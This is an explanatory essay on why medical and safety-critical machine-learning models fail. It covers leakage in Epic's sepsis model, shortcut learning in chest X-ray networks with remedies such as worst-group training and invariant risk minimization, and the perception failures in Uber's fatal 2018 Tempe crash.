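Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria as well as diagnostic codes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63.

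For every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for 181 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis, and missed the other 44 septic patients. About 5 of the 22 it caught had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one. The study's often-quoted figure of 7 percent is this group's share of all septic patients, not of those whom doctors had missed.

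### Scoring the model at earlier moments

The 2021 study counted scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, which is the usual way to test an early warning. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that in 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria, by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen). The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

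They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, from a period that overlaps with the first study, and took the highest score each patient had reached before a given cut-off. The cut-off made a large difference:

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% |
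| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% |

The model detected 79 percent of sepsis cases when all its scores were counted, and 20 percent when only scores from before the first order were counted. Even with all scores included, most alerts were false, though news reports described the AUC of 0.87 as meaning that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time.

A model with no medical knowledge at all could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order blood cultures for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950. The model's only input is whether there is an order, so it gives each patient a 1 or a 0. The septic patient scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 of the possible pairs, and each tie counts as half:

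$$\text{AUC} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

Before the doctors place their orders, every patient has a score of 0, and the AUC is 0.5. The model would perform well in tests on complete records, but it could never give a doctor new information. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

### How much of the drop is leakage

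The Michigan study shows convincingly that the model gave almost no useful warning before doctors at that hospital suspected sepsis. It is less conclusive about the reason, and Jenna Wiens, its corresponding author, says only that "we suspect" some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion.

Part of the drop must come from predicting earlier, with less information. The median record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar numbers of orders. The model still did worse before treatment, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders. They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the two cut-offs, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's loss of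 0.09 reflects the harder task, only the remaining 0.06 of Epic's loss is evidence of leakage.

Even that estimate is rough. Septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the comparison included the other patients' whole stays, those patients had far longer to reach a high score by chance, which might explain an AUC below 0.5. A more direct test would recalculate Epic's scores without the orders and measure how much they change.

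### Epic's replies and a randomized trial

In 2021, Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for a team that wanted to "cast a wide net," and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it missed at Michigan's. A higher threshold also would not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula.

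Epic's reply to the 2024 study was stronger. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organizations using the same model with different workflows had reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44 percent and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44 percent figure probably comes from comparing deaths before and after a hospital turned on the alerts, in which case other changes in care could explain some of the difference.

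There is better evidence that the warnings lead to faster antibiotics. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports a randomized study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where both clinicians and pharmacists could see the warnings. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the model as Epic's. Case Western Reserve University reports that patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. Hospital Healthcare Europe notes that the differences in hospital deaths and length of stay were not statistically significant.

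Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, fairly objected that studies like Michigan's had judged the score apart from the staff who use it. A doctor may suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it, so an alert that repeats the suspicion could speed up treatment, especially if it also reaches the pharmacist. But this benefit depends on the workflow, and another study that Kamran and colleagues cite found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

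### A second version, retrained at each hospital

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic also replaced the old labels with ones based on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

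The researchers followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Its AUC before sepsis onset ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can do more than reflect what doctors already suspect.

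The new model was better than the original, but by less than the difference between 0.90 and 0.47 suggests. The 2026 study included emergency visits, many of them only a few hours long, and patients on short visits are probably easier to rate as low risk. On these same patients, the original model reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis onset.

At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases would produce about 188 alerts per 1,000 patients. About 25 of those alerts would be correct, and another 16 cases would go undetected. The calculation leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

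The label also still depends on doctors' decisions. Under the study's version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an untreated patient counts as not septic. An alert could prompt the orders that later make it look correct. The researchers acknowledged this risk, but found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use.

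The official time of onset may also be too late to be a useful target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A warning 2 hours before that onset would count as early in a validation study but would come 5 hours after the average time these clinicians recommended.

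### Cutting off the inputs

Developers can use Kamran and colleagues' cut-offs in training as well as in testing. For each past patient, they would find the first order that suggests someone suspected sepsis and discard everything recorded after it. This is safer than deleting the columns for orders, because other columns can reveal the same suspicion. A lactate result, for example, exists only because someone requested the test, so its presence is informative whatever its value.

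It is hard to decide which orders should set the cut-off. Surgeons often give antibiotics to prevent infection, and a cut-off at that point would discard useful data about a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. A model that uses only data from before the cut-off may also be weak, as the simple Michigan model was at 0.51, but the hospital would then at least know that it had no early warning.

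### Testing at each hospital

Local validation matters because the same score means different things at different health systems. To catch 60 percent of cases with the new version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The original model's performance also varied across nine hospitals and was worse where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

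An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to do this work at each hospital, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national treatment guidelines to local patients. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models on their own, in which case developers would have to publish more about how they built and tested the models.

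### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. The alerts therefore cannot affect the orders, the labels or the patients' treatment, and the hospital can compare the model's warnings with what doctors did without them.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a silent run of the second version at three hospitals near Boston, which had not retrained it. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, they found an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. But staff receive alerts hour by hour. When they tested each hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The model did better on a similar test at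 the four health systems in the 2026 validation, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Retraining may be part of the reason, although the patients and methods also differed.

The Boston team also simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after it goes off, a common remedy for excessive alerts. This reduced the AUC to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later one that mattered, and the simulation showed how hospitals could discover this problem without putting patients at risk.

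A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, since nobody responds to them. To find out, a hospital would need a randomized trial like MetroHealth's, but large enough to detect a difference in deaths. Neither of these 2026 evaluations measured whether the second version saves lives.

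## The chest X-ray model that recognized the hospital

Epic's original sepsis model could use doctors' orders as a clue because its developers had included them among the inputs. A network that reads only a chest X-ray can have a similar problem, because the image also carries traces of the machine that took it, the way a technician positioned the patient, and the software that stored the file. If these traces correlate with disease in the training data, the network can use them alongside, or instead of, the appearance of the lungs.

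### Three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the clinical center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

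Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. But Mount Sinai's standard for labeling an image positive was also looser than at the other two hospitals. The software that extracted its labels from written reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

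The researchers trained the same type of image-recognition network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data, and on both together. They then measured its AUC on new patients from each system:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

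The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, but 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each system's patients separately. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases in the pooled test, the network wrongly flagged 29 percent of the patients without pneumonia. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of cases at a single site, it wrongly flagged 55 percent of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 77 percent at NIH and in Indiana. A developer who published only the pooled result would have overstated the network's accuracy at all three sites.

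The evidence from Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The networks trained on one system did slightly worse there than on images from their own system, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Of the three networks, the one trained on both systems had the highest AUC in Indiana. Pooling the data may well have made it better at reading lungs, even though most of its apparent improvement on the pooled test had another cause.

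### How knowing the hospital raises the score

Suppose that two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each. At hospital A, 30 percent of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 2 percent do. A model ignores the lungs completely and gives every patient from A a high score and every patient from B a low one. AUC compares each of the 320 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,680 who don't, which makes 537,600 pairs:

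- In 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from A and the other is from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the model is wrong.
- In the remaining 229,600 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital. Their scores are equal, and a tie counts as half.

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{294{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 229{,}600}{537{,}600} \approx 0.76$$

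Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC there is 0.5.

A model can also combine information about the lungs and the hospital. If it has an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital and always ranks patients from A above patients from B, its AUC on the pooled patients is 0.87. The bottom row of the table shows this case. When Zech and colleagues ranked their pooled test patients by hospital system alone, the AUC was 0.861.

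Taking the hospital into account can be reasonable, because a patient at A is more likely to have pneumonia than one at B, and a good doctor would consider that too. But it would cause errors at a third hospital that had B's equipment and patients as sick as A's. The odds of pneumonia are 30 to 70 at A and 2 to 98 at B, so the odds at A are 21 times those at B. At the third hospital, the evidence in a patient's lungs would therefore have to be 21 times stronger to get the same score as at A.

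### Where the network found the hospital

Nobody gave the network the name of the hospital, so Zech and colleagues trained another network to test whether the images showed which hospital they came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

They then divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions. On average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a small metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and each hospital has its own style of token. But covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because most of the other regions also identified it. The researchers suspect this is because each site takes, processes and compresses its images slightly differently.

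Training a model for a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

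A network can identify a hospital, but a pneumonia model might not use this information. To find out whether it does, the team built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5 percent of the 20,000 had pneumonia. When the rate was 5 percent at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same sites and 0.641 in Indiana.

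The study's best evidence for the shortcut is that changing the pneumonia rates alone added 0.16 to the internal score, and that gain disappeared in Indiana. The fall from 0.732 to 0.641 suggests that the shortcut also made the network worse at reading lungs, but this is less certain because, with only 39 cases, the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap.

### COVID-19 images from two sources

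In 2020, researchers rushed to build networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and many reported excellent accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined how the developers had assembled their data. Hospitals had released few COVID-19 images, so developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. A network could therefore classify every image correctly by using any difference that revealed which collection it came from.

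DeGrave and colleagues reconstructed such a dataset. Its 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images were the NIH X-rays that Zech's team had used. They built a second dataset that should have been safer, with 1,596 positive images and 96,270 negative ones, all from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region.

In their 2020 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from whichever dataset was used for training, but only 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other when the networks were tested on the dataset they had not been trained on. So the Spanish dataset was hardly safer, probably because its negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

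AUC can fall even when a network has not used a shortcut. For instance, the published figures might have shown more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays, which would have made the outside test harder. The team checked this by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks.

They then looked for the shortcuts themselves in three ways.

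Saliency maps estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The software gradually blends a reference image into the patient's X-ray and records how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel at each step. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, or arrows drawn on the published figures.

The team also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and altered the borders. The original networks reliably changed their diagnosis when given the altered images.

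The most direct method was to edit an image by hand and see how the prediction changed. In one pair of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, the researchers swapped the left-right markers. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. The probability for the patient with COVID-19 stayed near 99 percent, so this network was evidently using other evidence as well.

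These methods complement one another. A saliency map can show which part of an X-ray a network relies on, but not which feature of that part matters. Editing the image can establish that a particular mark changes the prediction, but someone has to think of testing that mark. The generators search more widely, although the original network may ignore some of the differences they find.

The study also showed that external validation can miss shortcuts that work at more than one hospital. A network can determine a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam passed through the body from front to back or from back to front, even at hospitals it was not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the training hospital and the new one, a network could score well at both by recognizing men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that even part of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76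 may have come from shortcuts.

### Training for the worst group

A shortcut that fails badly for a few patients can still lower the average error, so one remedy is to change what training minimizes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups and minimize the average loss in whichever group is currently doing worst:

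$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *g* is a group, *n_g* is the number of examples in it, and the other symbols mean the same as in ordinary training.

The two invented hospitals show what this changes. There are four groups, one for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes are expensive. Consider three models that know nothing about lungs. One predicts 30 percent at hospital A and 2 percent at B, another predicts the overall rate of 16 percent for everyone, and the last predicts 50 percent for everyone:

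| Group | Patients | 30% at A, 2% at B | 16% for everyone | 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pneumonia | 300 | 1.20 | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| A, no pneumonia | 700 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| B, pneumonia | 20 | 3.91 | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| B, no pneumonia | 980 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Average over all patients | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training selects the model that bases its predictions on the hospital, because that model has the lowest average loss. Worst-group training rules it out because its loss is 3.91 for the 20 pneumonia patients at hospital B. Under worst-group training, a model that gives every patient a 50 percent chance of pneumonia does better, and it can improve only by using something that separates sick patients from healthy ones at both hospitals, such as how their lungs look.

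The drawback is that a prediction of 50 percent is not a realistic risk for anyone at either hospital. Doctors could therefore use the resulting scores to rank patients, but would have to convert them before reading them as probabilities.

The choice of groups is crucial. If the groups were just the two hospitals, the model that uses the hospital would still do best. The higher of its two average losses would be 0.61, at A, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for the other two models. So developers have to suspect a particular shortcut in advance and label every training image for it, although they don't need these labels once the model is in use. Every group must also contain some patients. The first COVID-19 dataset had no positive images from NIH and no negative ones from the published figures, so it had no images on which the shortcut would fail.

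Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way was 97.3 percent accurate on average but 60.0 percent accurate in the worst group. In a second test, a network had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the men in the training data were blond. With ordinary training, it was 41.1 percent accurate in the worst group.

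Worst-group training alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent for birds but left it at 41.1 percent for hair. A large network can memorize its training examples, including the rare ones, so the loss in every group falls to almost nothing and leaves training with little to improve. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents memorization, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent for birds and 86.7 percent for hair, while average accuracy fell by only about a point. The method needs both parts, because ordinary training with the same penalty did even worse on the rare groups than before.

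### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Developers often can't identify the shortcut, but they usually know where each image came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that uses only this information. In the paper's example, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the network classifies landscapes and fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

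Suppose the photographs come from two countries, called environments in this method. In the first, 80 percent of the cows stand on grass and 80 percent of the camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90 percent. If there are as many cows as camels, a green background means an 80 percent chance of a cow in the first country and a 90 percent chance in the second, so no single rule based on the background is right in both. The animal's shape, however, indicates a cow equally well in each country. The method therefore looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

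To do this, it splits the network into a part Φ that turns an image into features and a final classifier *w* that turns features into a prediction. *R^e* is the average loss in environment *e*:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition after "subject to" requires that the same final classifier be the best possible one in every environment. Checking this exactly would mean solving a new training problem at every step, so in practice researchers add a penalty:

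$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Now *w* is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's score. The gradient measures whether the loss in environment *e* would fall if the score were slightly more or less extreme. A network that classifies backgrounds with 85 percent confidence is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so it is penalized in both. The number *λ* determines how much the penalty counts.

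Applied to hospitals A and B, however, the formula would favor the shortcut it is supposed to remove. A model that predicts 30 percent for every image from A and 2 percent for every image from B is correct on average at both. Making its scores more or less extreme would not help at either hospital, so its penalty is zero. A model that predicts 16 percent for everyone is too low at A and too high at B, so its penalty is above zero.

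The reason is that the definition used by Arjovsky and colleagues compares environments only on features that occur in more than one of them, and features that identify the hospital never do. Because pneumonia is more common at hospital A, the same cloudy patch on a lung also means a higher chance of pneumonia there, so even a real sign of disease has no fixed relation to the label. The method is more suitable for a clue that exists at every hospital but varies in strength. The use of a portable scanner might be such a clue if the hospitals had similar rates of disease.

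*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) adds a mathematical objection. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a network can come close to satisfying the penalty and behave as intended on nearly all of its training data, yet act just like an ordinarily trained network on sufficiently different data, which is where the method is needed.

It also needs information about which environment each example comes from. According to *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), an extension called ZIN can infer the environments from other information about each example. For X-rays, this might be the date or the scanner model, but someone still has to record it.

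### Ordinary training, properly tuned

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for making networks work in unfamiliar settings, but their inventors had usually tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent invariant risk minimization, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

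The researchers used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all the domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain. They gave every method the same network and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. They ran the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

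Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy on the unseen domains, compared with 66.0 percent for invariant risk minimization and 65.5 percent for worst-group training. The best of the nine averaged 67.2 percent. Whichever way the researchers chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best results they found in earlier papers on four of the collections. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning, and random changes to the training images, such as cropping them and shifting their colors. Randomly varying color, for example, makes it useless as a shortcut.

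The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. One collection contains handwritten digits colored so that the color is misleading in the test domain. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8 percent on this collection and ordinary training scored 52.0. When they used images from the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2 and 58.5 percent. So invariant risk minimization can remove a shortcut if someone already has data in which the shortcut fails. A hospital about to receive a model might be able to provide such data, but a developer who wants to sell to hospitals everywhere cannot collect it from all of them.

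The study is a strong reason to distrust claims that a new training method solves the problem. It is weaker evidence against the method of Sagawa and colleagues, because it tested worst-group training with whole domains as the groups, and that version keeps the shortcut in the two-hospital example. Also, none of the seven collections was medical, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

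### Large pretrained image models

Since then, many developers have switched to foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a broad collection of images, often together with text. This broader training might make them rely less on accidental patterns in a particular dataset.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that edits chest X-rays to add a chosen disease, which lets researchers compare a model's predictions for two images that differ mainly in that disease. Many publicly available models, including foundation models, used what the researchers call off-target pathology, meaning that they responded to signs of a disease other than the one they were supposed to detect.

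This kind of shortcut differs from a metal token. Two lung diseases may occur together at most hospitals, so a model that confuses them could pass external validation almost anywhere. It would fail for a patient who has only one of the diseases, and that patient might then receive the wrong treatment.

*RoentMod* reports that adding the edited images to the training data removed the shortcut. Like the beach pictures in the slippery-road example, the edited images break up a coincidence in the training data. The result is promising, but the method works only for findings that the generator can edit. It also requires good edits, because any traces the generator leaves in the images would give the model a new shortcut.

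In August 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* added another example. MedCLIP is a network pretrained on medical images and text. It dates from 2022, so the finding may not apply to the newest models, but it suggests that pretraining on medical data is not enough to prevent shortcuts. Making such networks larger may not be an option either. According to *RoentMod*, privacy rules and limited access to data make it impractical to match the scale of large language models.

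*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares training methods that try to separate the features of a disease from those of a confounder, such as the scanner or the patient's demographic group. Like worst-group training, these methods work best when developers know which confounder to remove.

### Whether the data are to blame

One could argue that the networks worked correctly and that the problem was the data developers gave them, in which the hospital predicted the disease. On this view, the solution is better data.

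When Zech's team made pneumonia equally common at both sites, the gap between internal and external scores nearly vanished without any change to the learning method. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, said that new network designs had a limited effect, while "collecting better data, had a very sizable impact." He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images of patients with and without the disease, and that clinicians help look for confounders before training starts.

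Developers can also check a dataset before they use it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, then sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. Both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither was in three collections that medical professionals assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that screens large datasets and suggests which images a person should inspect. The paper also cautions that adding more data doesn't necessarily help, though adding data with less bias can.

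Still, the reply understates the role of the learning method. The COVID-19 images did contain signs of disease in the lungs, and the generators found them. A medical student studying the same images would probably have ignored the arrows, knowing that a person drew them after the diagnosis. Ordinary training does not give the network that fact, and the training formula leads it to use the markers in the data as well as the lungs if both help.

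The argument for better data also assumes that people can find the flaws in time. The Valencia dataset was meant to be better, but it failed almost as badly as the first. Nobody at Mount Sinai had planned to store one department's images in inverted colors. A check for sharpness and contrast would not have found the tokens or the drawn arrows. Even a single institution's data can be inconsistent over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period. A shortcut may not be the cause, since the disease, the patients or the equipment may have changed, but balancing the images by hospital would not have prevented the drop.

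These studies are good evidence for the weak claim that training a network to minimize error does not guarantee that it will use the features its designers intended. They give little support to the strong claim that error minimization can never lead to the right features, because equalizing the pneumonia rates and adding edited X-rays both changed what the networks relied on.

Shortcuts created by medical treatment itself are the hardest to detect and remove. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images labeled as pneumothorax show patients who already have the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital, because doctors everywhere use them, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who still need one. Combining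 data from more hospitals would not help, since the tube and the collapse appear together in all of them. Developers would need X-rays taken before treatment, or a person to mark every tube so that untreated patients can be grouped separately.

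## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road almost six seconds before reaching her, but its software never classified her consistently or predicted that she would cross. The car hit and killed her. Some of the errors came from perception, which developers of such cars train on examples, and others came from rules that engineers had chosen.

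The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own driving system. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) identified the pedestrian as Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

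### The last six seconds

The SUV carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software combined their data and labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go. The recorded data show how the label and the prediction for Herzberg changed:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
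|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
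| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the SUV's way. At that point she was partly in its lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. That would have been safe if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right.

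At 1.2 seconds before the collision, the software could no longer steer around Herzberg and registered an emergency. By design, it then waited one second before acting. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

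### How the label determined the prediction

The software predicted an object's path using its label and its earlier positions, known as its tracking history. The label supplied a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. The tracking history showed how the object had been moving.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. The software assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Each switch between "vehicle" and "other" therefore removed the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road.

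Even when a label lasted for more than one reading, the software had little record of the pedestrian's movement. It first labeled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and predicted a path along the left lane a tenth of a second later. In that time she would have moved about seven inches, probably too little to outweigh the assumption that bicycles follow their lane.

Her full tracking history would have been much more informative. She was about 10 feet from the curb of the central median when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the curb, judging by the NTSB's lane widths. She had therefore walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace, she would be about 43 feet from the curb when the SUV arrived, within its lane, which extended from about 33 to 47 feet.

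These distances are approximate, but they suggest that extending her path in a straight line would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, when the SUV was 243 feet away. Even within the software's limits on braking, the SUV could have stopped in about 140 feet.

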